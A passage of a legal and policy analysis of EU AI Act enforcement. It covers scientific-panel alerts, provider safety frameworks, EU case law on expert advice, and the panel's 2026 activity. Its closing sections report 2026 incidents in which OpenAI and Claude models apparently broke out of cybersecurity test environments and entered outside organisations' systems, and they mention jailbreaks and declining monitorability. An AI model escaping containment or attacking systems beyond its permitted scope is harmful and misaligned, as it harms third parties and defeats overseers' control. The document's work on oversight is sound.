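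The safety margin has to allow for tests that underestimated the model, abilities that improve after the assessment, and people who get around the safeguards. If the company can't judge the risks acceptable, it must not go ahead with the model as planned. It has to restrict or withdraw the model where necessary, add safeguards, and assess the risks again.

The framework needs only a "high-level description" of these measures. Much of the detail belongs in the model report, which must justify the company's decision to release the model and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The AI Office should therefore read both documents before it calls a framework too vague.

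### Three ways a framework can fail

Some safety frameworks are inadequate as written. If a framework includes no test of whether a model can break into hospital networks, staff can follow it and still miss that danger. Some companies have a good framework but don't follow it, as when managers skip the hacking test to meet a launch date. A company may also follow a sensible framework and still release a dangerous model, for instance if the danger appears only when someone connects the model to a tool that did not exist at launch.

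When signatories reassess their frameworks, they have to examine "adequacy" and "adherence" separately. The Code has no term for a danger that arises even though the framework was good and the provider followed it. Such a danger need not involve a breach at first, but the provider has to respond to it and could be at fault if it has changed nothing a few months later. A serious incident or a near miss can require a new assessment of the framework, even if it involved another provider's similar model.

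The right remedy also depends on the cause of the failure. If a company ignores its framework, ordering it to write a better one would achieve little. Giving someone at the company the authority to stop a launch would do more good.

Breaking one's own framework is not in itself an offence under the AI Act. A company that promised ten tests and ran eight has broken its commitment under the Code to carry out its framework, but it may still have met Article 55 if eight tests were enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that California's SB 53, by contrast, sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a provider's own framework, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The EU approach has the advantage of not punishing companies for promising more than the law requires.

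### The argument in four premises

The argument from an alert to a finding against a framework has four premises:

1. The alert identifies a concrete risk from a model.
2. An adequate framework would have identified or limited that risk.
3. The provider's failure to do so breaches Article 55 or a commitment in the Code.
4. The Commission can establish this with its own evidence.

If all four premises are true, the Commission can find the framework inadequate. The alert mainly supports the first premise, and the AI Office has to gather most of the evidence for the other three. The Commission could also reach this conclusion without an alert, for example by reading a framework and noticing that it contains no measurable tiers.

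### Whether the risk is real

The provider can reply that the panel only suspects a risk. This is a good objection, since an alert requires only a reason to suspect one, and most of the members who voted for it may not have seen the confidential evidence. If the Commission later tests the model and finds that it cannot do what the panel feared, the argument normally ends.

The Commission should therefore treat the alert as a reason to test the model, then rely on the result. If the evaluation confirms the danger, the strength of the panel's original evidence no longer matters.

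A suspicion that turns out to be wrong can still expose a fault in the provider's process. The Code requires signatories to gather outside information about each systemic risk, using methods such as literature reviews and searches of incident databases. Suppose two studies published months before a launch suggested that models of this type could help novices attack hospitals. If the provider never looked into those studies, its process was poor even if its model proves harmless. But the Commission has few staff and would probably not spend a year litigating over a harmless model.

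### Whether a better framework would have made a difference

The second premise is the hardest to establish, because a model can be dangerous even if the framework behind it was adequate. The Code requires companies to keep risk acceptable, not to eliminate it, and some dangers will get past even a careful company.

Suppose companies with good safety frameworks release 50 models and companies with poor ones release another 50. One model in the first group and five in the second have a serious hidden danger. If the panel issues an alert about each of these six models, five of the alerts concern companies with poor frameworks. An alert would then be strong evidence of a poor framework, but if the Commission treated it as proof, it would wrongly find a framework inadequate in one of the six cases. It would also overlook the 45 models that came from poor frameworks but happened to be safe.

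These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. They show why the Commission can't conclude from the danger alone that the framework was inadequate. It has to ask what a competent provider would have done with the knowledge available at the time.

In the hospital example, hacking is one of the four named risks, so the provider can't argue that it had no reason to test for it. The AI Office would then ask whether the testing methods available before the launch would have revealed the ability. If so, and if the framework did not call for those methods, the second premise is probably true. The Office would also need to rule out a one-off mistake, such as running the right test on the wrong version of the model.

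Even if no test available at the time would have found the ability, an adequate framework might still have limited the damage. The Code's examples of safeguards include giving access only to vetted users at first and expanding it gradually as the provider learns how people use the model. A provider that gave everyone full access on the first day would have to explain why it thought this was safe.

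The provider may also have found the danger and decided that it was acceptable. In that case, its tests worked, and the dispute is about whether its criteria for accepting risk were reasonable and whether it applied them.

Comparisons between companies can help in judging whether a framework is adequate. In a study for the non-profit SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues scored the published frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest score, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that followed the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. If a framework lacks a measure that several competitors have adopted, its provider will struggle to argue that the measure is impractical.

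A low score does not show that a company has broken EU law. Stelling and colleagues compared the frameworks with an ideal drawn from older industries, not with Article 55. They checked whether each commitment was present, not how good it was or whether the company kept it. The scores also date from 2025, before the Commission could enforce the rules, and companies may have improved their frameworks since.

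Scores are low across the industry, so if "state of the art" meant only what the best companies do, companies could all have weak frameworks and still comply. Several companies in the study measured risk relative to their competitors, which could allow their standards to fall together. The Code partly prevents this by requiring frameworks to be state-of-the-art and also to keep risks acceptable. A company therefore can't defend an unacceptable risk just by showing that its rivals accept it too.

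Sometimes the provider's own model report will be enough to show that an alert calls for a new assessment. Suppose the provider justified its launch on the assumption that nobody could reliably get past its safeguards, and wrote that the justification would fail if someone did. If the alert documents a reliable method, the justification fails on the provider's own terms. The panel would not normally know the report's contents, but the AI Office can compare the alert with the report.

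### Whether the failure breaks the law

A provider can also argue, correctly, that Article 55 requires it to assess and mitigate risks, not to succeed every time. But the article also governs how providers do this work. The consolidated text of July 2026, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, requires them to evaluate models with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art" and to assess the sources of systemic risks as well as the risks themselves. A provider that used outdated tests may therefore have broken Article 55 even if nothing went wrong, while one that worked carefully and missed a danger may have complied.

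The European Commission (2025) announced in its guidelines for providers that, for signatories of the Code, it would focus its enforcement on whether they adhere to their commitments. This makes some failures easier to identify. For example, the Code explicitly requires "open-ended testing", in which testers look for unexpected behaviour without a fixed list of questions, so a framework that provides only for standard multiple-choice tests falls short.

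However, the Commission can fine a provider only for the offences listed in the Act, and breaking a voluntary code is not one of them. The provider could reply that it met Article 55 in another way, and the Code recognises that companies may find more efficient methods that are at least as safe. The Commission would therefore have to explain why the provider failed to fulfil its duties under Article 55 by omitting the test. This would be easier if the Commission's own open-ended testing had found the danger within a few days.

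Providers also have some room to dispute what the law means. The Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) quotes the commentary's general editor, Christoph Winter, as saying that many of the most consequential provisions have more than one reasonable interpretation. The Commission can fine a provider only for intentional or negligent conduct, so a company that followed a reasonable interpretation could argue that it was not negligent. That defence would be much weaker if a court or the Commission had rejected the interpretation in an earlier case.

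According to the European Commission's guidelines, providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance. If an alert revealed a serious danger in one of these models before that deadline, the provider would have a strong argument that it had not yet broken Article 55.

Under the guidelines, the Commission also plans to take into account that external evaluators are still developing their methods and may initially be inconsistent. A provider that hired a reputable evaluator and relied on a reasonable test that later proved flawed should therefore have a good defence, at least in the first years.

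### Whether the Commission can prove it

The Commission can test a model, but the test shows only what the model can do now, not what the provider knew at launch or whether staff followed the framework. The provider may also have changed the model several times since launch. Its lawyers would surely raise this objection, and an evaluation alone cannot answer it.

The Commission would have to combine its evaluation with the company's records. Signatories must give each update of their framework a date and a version number, and describe how and why they changed it, which lets the AI Office establish which rules applied on launch day. The model report must contain all the results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The Office can ask for more samples.

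Suppose a company reports that its model failed at every simulated attack on a hospital. The Office repeats the test with software tools that were widely available when the model launched, and the model succeeds in half its attempts. The samples show that the company never gave the model those tools. If the framework did not require testers to use them, the Office has linked the danger to a weakness in the framework. If it did, the company failed to follow its own rules.

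After a serious incident, the Code requires signatories to analyse the root cause and describe any safeguards that failed or were circumvented. They must send an initial report within two to 15 days of learning that their model was involved, depending on the type of harm. Under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the Office could still use the report to decide which records to request.

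The European Commission's procedural rules also allow it to disclose and use information from the panel's internal documents where necessary to prove an infringement.

Under the same rules, a limited number of the provider's outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the Commission's unredacted file, except for internal documents and some especially sensitive material. They must keep what they see confidential, even from the provider. They would look for mistakes in any test the Commission relied on, so the AI Office should keep records detailed enough for a critic to repeat its work.

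### A vague framework with no visible danger

Four hypothetical cases show how far an alert would help. In the first, a company promises in its safety framework to "consider appropriate safeguards" if a model becomes severely dangerous, but the framework doesn't define severe danger or name any safeguards. The company's model already counts as having systemic risk, but nobody has found a specific threat from it.

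The panel can't issue a useful alert here because it has no concrete risk to report, and classifying the model again would change nothing. The AI Office can still act by itself. It can request the framework and the model report and check whether either contains the measurable tiers that the Code requires. The company might argue that the Code allows less detailed documents where the risks are smaller. That could excuse a short framework, but probably not one without any measurable tiers.

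This case may be common. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps such as pausing development. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. If their current frameworks have the same weakness, alerts are a poor way to find it. The panel would do better to write an opinion explaining what makes a tier measurable.

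### A detailed framework that the company ignored

The second company has an excellent framework, which requires an outside laboratory to test each model's hacking ability before release. When a rival announces a launch, the company's managers release its model without the test.

A panel member might notice that the company's public documents do not mention the test. But a missing test isn't a concrete risk, so this alone would not justify an alert. If independent researchers then showed that the model could break into hospital networks, the panel could issue an alert. It would provide evidence of the danger and perhaps suggest that the company had not tested for it.

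The AI Office would need internal records to prove that managers had skipped the test. If they prove it, the Office should find that the company failed to carry out its framework, not that the framework was inadequate, because the company could easily defend the framework as written.

The Office might still find fault with how the framework allocates responsibility if managers could skip a required test without anyone outside the product team noticing. One missed test could be an isolated lapse, but five in a row would suggest that nobody had the authority or the time to enforce the rules.

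### A risk outside the framework's categories

In the third case, several European electricity grid operators use the same model to advise their control-room staff. Researchers find that the model gives a wrong instruction whenever two rare faults occur together. If operators followed the instruction, they could cause a blackout across several countries. The company's framework covers only the Code's four named risks, which do not include this danger.

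The scientific panel can issue a qualified alert because the researchers have described a specific failure that could affect several countries. The alert would show that the framework misses a type of risk. The Code requires companies to look for risks beyond the four it names, so a framework with no process for doing so is inadequate as written. Most companies in the SaferAI study scored close to zero on commitments to find previously unknown risks.

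The company's best defence would be that this is not a systemic risk. Under the Act, a systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and weaker models also give wrong instructions. The panel could reply that operators would only trust a highly capable model with this work. A court could accept either argument. If it accepted the company's, Article 55 would not cover the danger, even though the danger is real.

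If the company had searched for other risks but missed this combination of faults, its framework might have been adequate until the alert. It would have less of an excuse afterwards, because the Code requires signatories to take account of relevant information that the scientific panel or the AI Office communicates to them. But the panel sends an alert to the Office, and the company may never see it. The Office should therefore tell the company about the danger promptly, both to protect the public and to prevent the company from later claiming it didn't know.

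### A provider that did not sign the Code

The fourth company hasn't signed the Code's safety chapter, and its model can help a novice make a dangerous virus. The panel can issue an alert on the same terms as for a signatory, but the alert can't show that the company broke a commitment under the Code, because the company made none.

The company still has to show that it meets Article 55 by other adequate means. Under the Commission's guidelines, it is expected to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they ensure compliance. It can do this with a "gap analysis" that compares its measures with those in the Code. The same applies to a company that signed only the other chapters. The Office may also send these companies more requests for information and access to their models, because it knows less about how they work.

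A gap in a company's safety framework is not automatically a breach. The Code normally requires outside evaluators to test a model, but a company might instead rely on a large internal team that reports directly to its board. The company would then have to explain why this team is an adequate substitute. An alert about a danger that the team missed would make the explanation much less convincing, although the company could argue that outside evaluators would have missed it too.

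An alert could do more damage to a non-signatory than to a signatory. A signatory can show that it took steps the Commission has already judged adequate, whereas a non-signatory has asked the Commission to trust its own method, and the alert suggests that the method failed. The Commission would probably still have to prove the infringement before imposing a fine.

The Code may influence how the AI Office judges every company, including those that refused to sign it. Mätzler infers from the first requests for information that the Office expects providers either to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. The Office also sent providers of systemic-risk models additional questions about Article 55. A non-signatory could fairly object that the law requires it to comply with the Act, not with each chapter of a voluntary code, but it would still be wise to explain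 every important difference between its measures and the Code's.

### What "appropriate" and "acceptable" mean

The Code requires "appropriate" tiers, "appropriate" safeguards and an "appropriate" safety margin to keep risks "acceptable". A provider could argue that such words are too vague to enforce. Lawyers and technical experts can make them more precise, and the Commission has already published an example.

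The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is a report on Commitment 8 of the Code, which covers who in a company is responsible for systemic risk. It interprets the Code's wording in light of the surrounding text, related laws and the purpose of each rule. It also applies the general principles of EU law of proportionality and *effet utile*, the latter of which favours interpretations that give a rule practical effect. It then looks at good practice in other safety-critical industries and recommends what companies should do first, with a detailed checklist for defining responsibilities.

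The report does not bind the courts, but the same method could help with a disputed framework. Commitment 8 requires companies to give the people responsible for systemic risk appropriate resources, including staff, money, information and computing power. Suppose a company's framework calls for tests that take 1,000 hours on its chips, and the safety team gets 100 hours. An expert can show that the team could not have completed the tests, without anyone needing a general definition of "appropriate".

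The Code already has some precise wording of this kind. It presumes that a company has allocated responsibility properly if, among other things, it has a senior manager who monitors systemic risk and does not run research or product development. Companies may organise themselves differently, but the presumption gives the AI Office something definite to compare them with.

The panel could help do the same for safeguards. The Code requires them to be "sufficiently robust" against attacks such as jailbreaking, in which users trick a model into ignoring its safety rules. Suppose published jailbreaks get past one company's filter in 40 attempts out of 100, while three competitors with similar models keep the figure below five at little extra cost. This evidence doesn't establish exactly how robust a filter must be, but the company would find it very hard to argue that its filter is good enough,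 particularly since signatories have agreed to interpret the Code in light of its aim of reducing systemic risk.

"Acceptable" is a more difficult word because it involves a value judgment. Experts can estimate the chance that a model will help someone start an epidemic, but they cannot determine by experiment how much of that risk Europeans should tolerate. Under the Code, the company makes the first judgment and must choose and justify its own criteria.

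Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, criticises this reliance on companies' own definitions. Companies decide what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing. Martino Lena argues that they are not held accountable for these choices and do not have to disclose them as choices, and proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without requiring companies to make them in a particular way.

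The criticism is too strong for companies that have signed the safety chapter. They have to explain in their model reports why the risks are acceptable and how they decided to go ahead. But these reports go to the AI Office, and the public may never see them. The Code doesn't specify how much testing is enough. A public taxonomy could help outsiders compare companies, though it wouldn't show the Commission which choices were wrong.

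The Commission can avoid part of this problem by holding a company to its own criteria. Suppose the company released a model because it estimated the annual chance of a serious attack at one in 1,000, and the Commission's evaluation suggests one in 20. The Commission can ask why the company's estimate was so much lower, and whether the company would have released the model given the higher estimate, without having to decide what level of risk Europeans should accept.

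This works only if the company has written down something that evidence can contradict. The Code requires measurable tiers, but it also lets companies express risk estimates in words such as "moderate", which a company can keep using after almost any test result. The AI Office therefore has good reason to check that the tiers are measurable when it first receives a framework, without waiting for an alert.

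## How far EU law obliges the Commission to heed expert advice

If the AI Office closes an alert, the panel's suspicion may never lead to an assessment of the provider's safety framework. How free the Office is to do this depends on the weight that EU law gives to expert advice. There are four possibilities:

1. The authority may ignore the advice.
2. The authority must consider the advice but can reject it without saying why.
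3. The authority may reject the advice only if it gives reasons.
4. The advice binds the authority, which must do what the experts recommend.

On the wording of the rules, a qualified alert is advice that the Commission must consider but can reject without saying why.

The panel's ordinary opinions have even less formal weight. When the Commission consulted the public on its draft rules, the Actuarial Association of Europe (2024) found the process for alerts well defined but asked whether the panel could issue opinions and recommendations without review by the AI Office. The final rules partly address this by letting members start "other tasks" on their own initiative. But they don't specify what the Office must do with an opinion, so formally it could ignore one.

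The EU's courts have developed stricter rules on expert advice, however, and these might apply to alerts too.

### The Pfizer judgment

The leading case, *Pfizer Animal Health v Council*, is about virginiamycin, an antibiotic that European farmers had put in pig and poultry feed for about 30 years to make the animals grow faster. Doctors did not use virginiamycin itself, but it belongs to a family of antibiotics that they used or might need in future (Paskalev 2012, *Taking Reasoning Seriously*). The fear was that bacteria in farm animals would become resistant to the whole family and pass the resistance on to people.

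After Denmark banned virginiamycin, the Commission asked the Scientific Committee on Animal Nutrition (SCAN), a permanent advisory body, to examine the Danish evidence. In July 1998 SCAN found no new evidence of a threat to human medicine and concluded that the data did not justify Denmark's ban. The Commission proposed an EU-wide ban anyway, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted it that December. Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, asked the Court of First Instance (now the General Court) to annul the ban.

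Pfizer lost in September 2002. According to the court's press release, reproduced in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), scientific advice does not bind a public authority unless legislation makes it binding. But an institution that departs from a committee's findings must first carefully and impartially examine all relevant aspects of the case, including the committee's reasoning.

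In a passage that Paskalev quotes, the court also requires the institution to give specific reasons for disregarding the opinion, and these must be "of a scientific level at least commensurate with that of the opinion". The Council therefore needed scientific grounds for rejecting SCAN's opinion, and voters' dislike of antibiotics in meat would not have been enough. Several specialist bodies, including the World Health Organization, had recommended ending the practice, either immediately or gradually. The court also let the Council rely on parts of SCAN's analysis while rejecting its conclusion.

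The Council argued that SCAN was the Commission's adviser, not its own. The court rejected this argument because the Council had not asked anyone else for a risk assessment and had relied partly on SCAN's.

The court did not make the advice binding, because SCAN's members had "neither democratic legitimacy nor political responsibilities". They could assess the evidence on resistance, but the public authority had to decide how much risk society should accept.

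Legal scholars disagree about how strict this test is. According to Paskalev, Joseph Corkin thinks it is so easy to pass that EU institutions can usually protect a decision from review despite inconvenient advice, while Damian Chalmers and Elizabeth Fisher think it is too demanding. Paskalev agrees with Corkin that the institutions keep wide discretion, but agrees with Chalmers and Fisher that justifying its use takes considerable effort. He also shares their worry that this burden was so heavy that the institutions effectively never departed from their advisers again. If he is right, a duty to give reasons can make advice almost binding in practice.

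### Whether the Pfizer rule covers alerts

There are two good arguments that it does not. The first is that an alert reports a suspicion, whereas SCAN had assessed the evidence and reached a conclusion. If the Office closes an alert because its staff are busy with a more dangerous model, it has not contradicted the panel's science, so demanding scientific reasons from it would make little sense.

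The panel can issue an alert without confirming anything, because Article 90 requires only a reason to suspect. *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (Novelli, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) instead describes an alert on the classification ground as "confirming" that a model has high-impact capabilities. If that were correct, an alert would be much more like SCAN's opinion.

The second argument is that the court was reviewing the Council's reasons for banning a product. When the Office closes an alert, there may be no legal act for a court to review. *Commission of the European Communities v CEVA Santé Animale SA* (2005) is closer to this situation, because it concerned the Commission's inaction after a scientific committee had given its opinion on progesterone, a hormone used in veterinary medicines. The Court of Justice pointed out that the lower court had not explained why the Commission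 was obliged to follow the opinion. However, the companies were seeking damages, so the case does not settle whether the Commission must give reasons for not acting.

A weaker argument is that *Pfizer* doesn't apply because no law requires the Commission to have an alert before it acts. SCAN's task was to assist the Commission on request. The court also held that an authority must obtain the view of the competent scientific committee even where legislation doesn't require it, unless the authority can act on an equivalent scientific basis. In *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), which the Court of First Instance decided on the same day as *Pfizer*, the Council had banned another antibiotic without asking SCAN about it. The court accepted this because research on related antibiotics was already available, but it treated such cases as exceptional. The *Pfizer* rule therefore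 seems to depend more on the quality of the advice than on a formal duty to ask for it.

On that basis, there is a good case for treating alerts similarly. The panel's members are independent experts, they must give reasons, and an alert needs the support of a majority of all members. How much reasoning the Office must give would also depend on the alert. The Office could answer an alert based on two published tests with a page on why those tests were flawed, but it would need to write more if the panel had spent months on its own experiments.

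The best reading is probably in between. If the Office closes an alert because it thinks the panel is wrong about the model, it should give scientific reasons of similar quality to the panel's. If it closes the alert because other work is more urgent, it should only have to show that it considered the alert carefully and impartially. No court has decided this.

It would also be difficult to enforce, since outsiders may not know which kind of reason the Office had. The panel is an advisory body without an obvious right to sue, and a private person normally has to show that an EU decision affects them directly and individually. A member state could get into court more easily, but it would first have to learn about the closed alert and then persuade the judges that there was a reviewable act or an unlawful failure to act.

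Novelli and colleagues warn that the AI Office's support for the Commission is opaque, which can hide the reasons for decisions and make them harder to challenge. They therefore want the Office's contributions to be documented and disclosed. Their argument concerns the rules the Commission adopts under the Act, but it applies at least as well to a closed alert, which may leave no public record.

### Where Pfizer matters more

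The *Pfizer* rule fits much better once the Commission decides to act on an alert, because it then has to justify a measure. Suppose the three panel members who advise it at that stage conclude that a better filter would stop a model from helping hackers attack hospitals, but the Commission wants the model withdrawn. The Commission could still order the withdrawal, but it would be wise to explain in technical detail why the filter would not work. A court might give the advice of three experts less weight than an opinion from the whole panel, but it would probably still expect the Commission to respond to that advice.

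The Commission may also need scientific advice when there has been no alert. If it wanted to restrict a model because of a disputed danger, the provider could cite *Pfizer* and ask why the Commission had not consulted the panel. The Commission's best answer would be its own thorough evaluation, which could provide the equivalent scientific basis that the court accepts.

The Commission's decisions can also be annulled when it follows the experts. In another case from 2002, the Court of First Instance annulled Commission decisions on appetite suppressants that followed new opinions from the EU's scientific committee on medicines. The committee and the Commission both acknowledged that the data were identical to those behind an opinion and decision in 1996, and the assessment of acceptable risk had not changed. If the panel sent a second alert about a model without new evidence, the Commission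 could not justify changing its position just by citing the panel's votes.

### The European Systemic Risk Board

EU financial law contains a stronger duty to respond to warnings. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010) created the European Systemic Risk Board, which looks for dangers to the financial system as a whole. The regulation uses "systemic risk" differently, to mean a disruption of the financial system that could seriously harm the wider economy.

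The Systemic Risk Board can issue warnings, which identify a significant risk, and recommendations, which also propose what to do about it and by when. Both go to public authorities, such as governments and financial supervisors, not to individual banks. The Commission can also receive recommendations if they concern EU legislation.

The Systemic Risk Board can't force an authority to follow its recommendation, but the authority must tell the European Parliament, the Council, the Commission and the Board what it has done in response, and justify any inaction. If the Board finds the justification inadequate, it informs the authority, the Parliament, the Council and the relevant EU financial supervisors. If the recommendation was public, the Parliament can also invite the Board's chair to present that finding, and the authority can ask to take part in the discussion.

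This duty applies only to recommendations. An authority that receives a warning does not have to reply, although the Systemic Risk Board monitors what happens next.

| | Qualified alert | Systemic Risk Board warning | Systemic Risk Board recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes needed | Majority of all panel members | Majority of voting members present | Two-thirds of votes cast |
| Must it propose a remedy? | No | No | Yes, with a timeline |
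| What must the recipient do? | Evaluate it, then act or close it | No set response | Act or justify inaction |
| Is there a deadline? | Two weeks from a complete alert | No | Yes, set in the recommendation |

An alert resembles a warning more than a recommendation, because it need not propose a remedy. The AI Act is therefore stricter than the financial rules in one respect, because it requires the AI Office to take a decision. The comparison would most clearly support a duty to explain if the panel also recommended a specific step, such as testing the model's hacking ability within two months.

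The Systemic Risk Board also has very different members from the scientific panel. Most of its votes belong to the governors of national central banks, who already have public responsibilities for the economy. The board's closest equivalent to the panel is its Advisory Scientific Committee of 15 outside experts. This committee advises only on request and can't issue recommendations, though its chair and two vice-chairs have votes on the board. So even in finance, the EU has not given outside scientists the power to make authorities act or explain.

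### What a duty to explain would change

Suppose the panel warns that a model can disable hospital networks, and recommends that the AI Office test it within two months. Under rules like those in finance, the Office would have to run the test or explain to the panel in writing why it hadn't. It might answer that the provider had already fixed the flaw, or that the published attack worked only on an outdated version. If the panel then voted that the explanation was inadequate, it could tell the European Artificial Intelligence Board and the European Parliament, in confidence if necessary.

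The Systemic Risk Board normally needs two-thirds of its voting members to take part and two-thirds of the votes cast to adopt a recommendation. In a panel of 60, the same rule would let 27 members adopt one if only 40 voted, fewer than the 31 now needed for an alert. It would be odd to give the panel's advice more force while making it easier to adopt, so the present threshold should remain as a minimum.

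Stated reasons would mainly help the panel learn from a refusal. Members could avoid repeating a mistake the Office found in the evidence, or send a clearer alert if the Office had misunderstood it. Paskalev argues more broadly that stated reasons constrain an authority later because new evidence can undermine them. For example, if the Office closed an alert because the model could not carry out an attack without human help, and a new version could, the Office would have to reconsider or find a different reason.

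A duty to explain would also make it harder to drop an alert quietly for political reasons. The Office could invent a technical excuse, but 60 experts could check it.

### What speaks against it

The Commission answers to the European Parliament for its decisions and the panel does not. This is a strong argument against making alerts binding, but a weak one against requiring the Commission to give reasons when it departs from them, because the Commission would still decide. Under *Pfizer*, an authority may depart from scientific advice but must give scientific reasons for doing so.

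The danger of experts making political choices is more serious. Panel members can estimate how likely a model is to help someone attack a hospital, but they have no special authority to decide whether the model's benefits justify that risk. If an overstretched Office found it easier to follow every alert than to explain a refusal, the panel would in effect be making that decision. Chalmers and Fisher's criticism of *Pfizer* suggests this could happen. One way to limit the danger would be to require the Office to give scientific answers only to the panel's factual claims, and to let it say openly when it accepted the facts but judged the risk tolerable.

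A duty to explain would probably not slow the Office down in an emergency, because it would apply only when the Office decided not to act. Weak alerts would create the extra work, because a few dozen staff would have to write a careful answer within two weeks. The rules could solve this by letting the Office close the alert first and send its reasons a month later.

It would be harder to stop the Office from avoiding the duty. A request for information already counts as a measure, so the Office could send the provider a few questions, say it had acted and explain nothing. The duty would work only if it also applied when the Office ended its inquiries without a result.

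Confidentiality also makes it harder for the Office to explain its decisions, since its best reason may be in a provider's document that most panel members are not allowed to read. The Office could give the full explanation to the rapporteur and contributors and a shorter one to everyone else.

These problems are manageable if the Office only has to give the panel a brief explanation when it closes an alert. It has to evaluate every alert anyway, so it should already know its reasons, and writing a few paragraphs would take little extra work. Reports to the European Parliament and votes on whether an explanation is adequate are harder to justify for a new panel whose alerts have no public track record. The Commission could introduce the duty to explain by amending its own Implementing Regulation. Until then, the Office could give reasons voluntarily, since Article 19 does not prevent this.

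## What the panel did in 2026

By early December 2026, nobody had publicly reported a qualified alert, though the panel may have sent one in confidence. There is therefore no known example of the AI Office acting on or closing one. The panel's public record consists of a few meetings and some questions it helped the Office ask OpenAI and Anthropic after their models broke into other organisations' computers.

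### The incidents of July 2026

In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. A few days after OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic announced that some Claude models had got into the systems of three outside organisations, also during cybersecurity tests. Tech Policy Press called the OpenAI incident the first reported case of an autonomous AI agent carrying out an unexpected cyber operation.

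Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, according to officials quoted in a report on Euronext. The officials expected to receive more information and had not decided whether to "follow up more formally". The Commission could not yet use its enforcement powers, which began on 2 August, but the companies' duties under Article 55 had applied for almost a year.

Both incidents also involved risks that the Commission had listed. In a statement just before enforcement began, it named loss of control and cyber offence among the systemic risks that the new rules address (Fortune, 2026).

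### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen described the safety questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission wanted to know:

- how developers use cybersecurity and physical protection to stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model;
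- how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor the use of a model after releasing it.

These questions are about a company's general practices, whereas an alert would start from a suspicion about one model. Most of the answers should be in the company's safety framework.

News reports differ on how many companies received the safety questions. Euractiv reported that these questions went to some developers of the most advanced models, while more than 30 companies received questions about copyright. *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), a Reuters story published by Dunya News, reported that more than 30 companies received questions about safety and security first, and about transparency and copyright later. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*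 (Borak, 2026) also reported more than 30 recipients, in the United States, Europe and Asia.

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, reported that providers of systemic-risk models were asked extra questions about Article 55. This fits better with Euractiv's version, because it suggests that the other recipients got a shorter set. The Commission has not named the companies. Virkkunen confirmed that some are Chinese, and said that some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them for months.

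The AI Office titled these letters "Simple request for information". According to Euractiv, a company that does not answer can expect a second request, and risks a fine if it does not answer that one either.

There is no public sign that the scientific panel helped write the August requests. The Commission had appointed its members only 12 weeks earlier.

### The October meeting and the questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

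The panel's first known work on the incidents began at a special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October. The European Commission lists three topics: incidents in which developers lost control of models, the "monitorability" of models, and recursive self-improvement. Monitorability is how well people can follow what a model is doing and why. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then do the same.

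Virkkunen told the members in her opening remarks that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. According to Constantin, she added that the security questions covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The August requests therefore addressed, at least in general terms, the weakness that the July incidents had exposed.

Five days later, Euronews reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the incidents. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen spoke in Dublin the same day about the Office's requests, without naming either company.

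The panel contributed questions to the requests about these incidents. In its November account of the panel's work, the European Commission lists what the two companies had to answer:

- in which cases their models had breached containment, meaning that they got out of the environment meant to hold them;
- whether any of these cases affected the EU;
- what they had changed in their risk assessment and in their safety and security practices as a result.

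According to Uuk's summary of a story in the news outlet Rapporteur, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission also wanted information about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The panel had discussed monitorability in October, so this question may well have come from its members, but the Commission has not attributed any particular question to them.

It is also unclear whether the requests that Euronews reported on 14 October included the panel's questions. If so, the members had only a few days to write their questions. Rapporteur described the Commission as asking for "additional" information, so a second round of requests later in the autumn seems more likely.

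### The November meeting

On 23 November the panel held its second regular meeting, the first at which members met in person. The AI Office described its first enforcement actions in the morning. In the afternoon the members discussed the scope of their initial work in five areas:

- evaluations;
- cyber risk;
- harmful manipulation and "socio-technical" risks, which arise from the way people and institutions use a technology;
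- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks;
- loss of control.

Apart from evaluations and socio-technical risks, these are the four risks that the Code of Practice names. The choice makes sense because every company that has signed the Code's safety chapter must have measurable tiers for those four, and the panel could help the Office judge whether the tiers are any good. But "scoping" means deciding what to work on. Almost six months after their appointment, the members had helped with one set of urgent questions and were still planning the rest of their work.

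The panel's chair and vice-chair had met with the other advisory bodies the previous week to discuss how to work together. Before they joined the Advisory Forum on 16 November, the AI Office briefed the Forum on recent developments, including AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. The three bodies are therefore looking at much the same problems, though only the panel can issue an alert about them.

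### Whether the incidents would have justified an alert

An alert on the risk ground needs a reason to suspect a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level. The July incidents easily meet the requirement that the risk be concrete and identifiable. Models had already attacked company systems, and the two developers had admitted it, so the panel would not have had to predict such an attack from laboratory scores.

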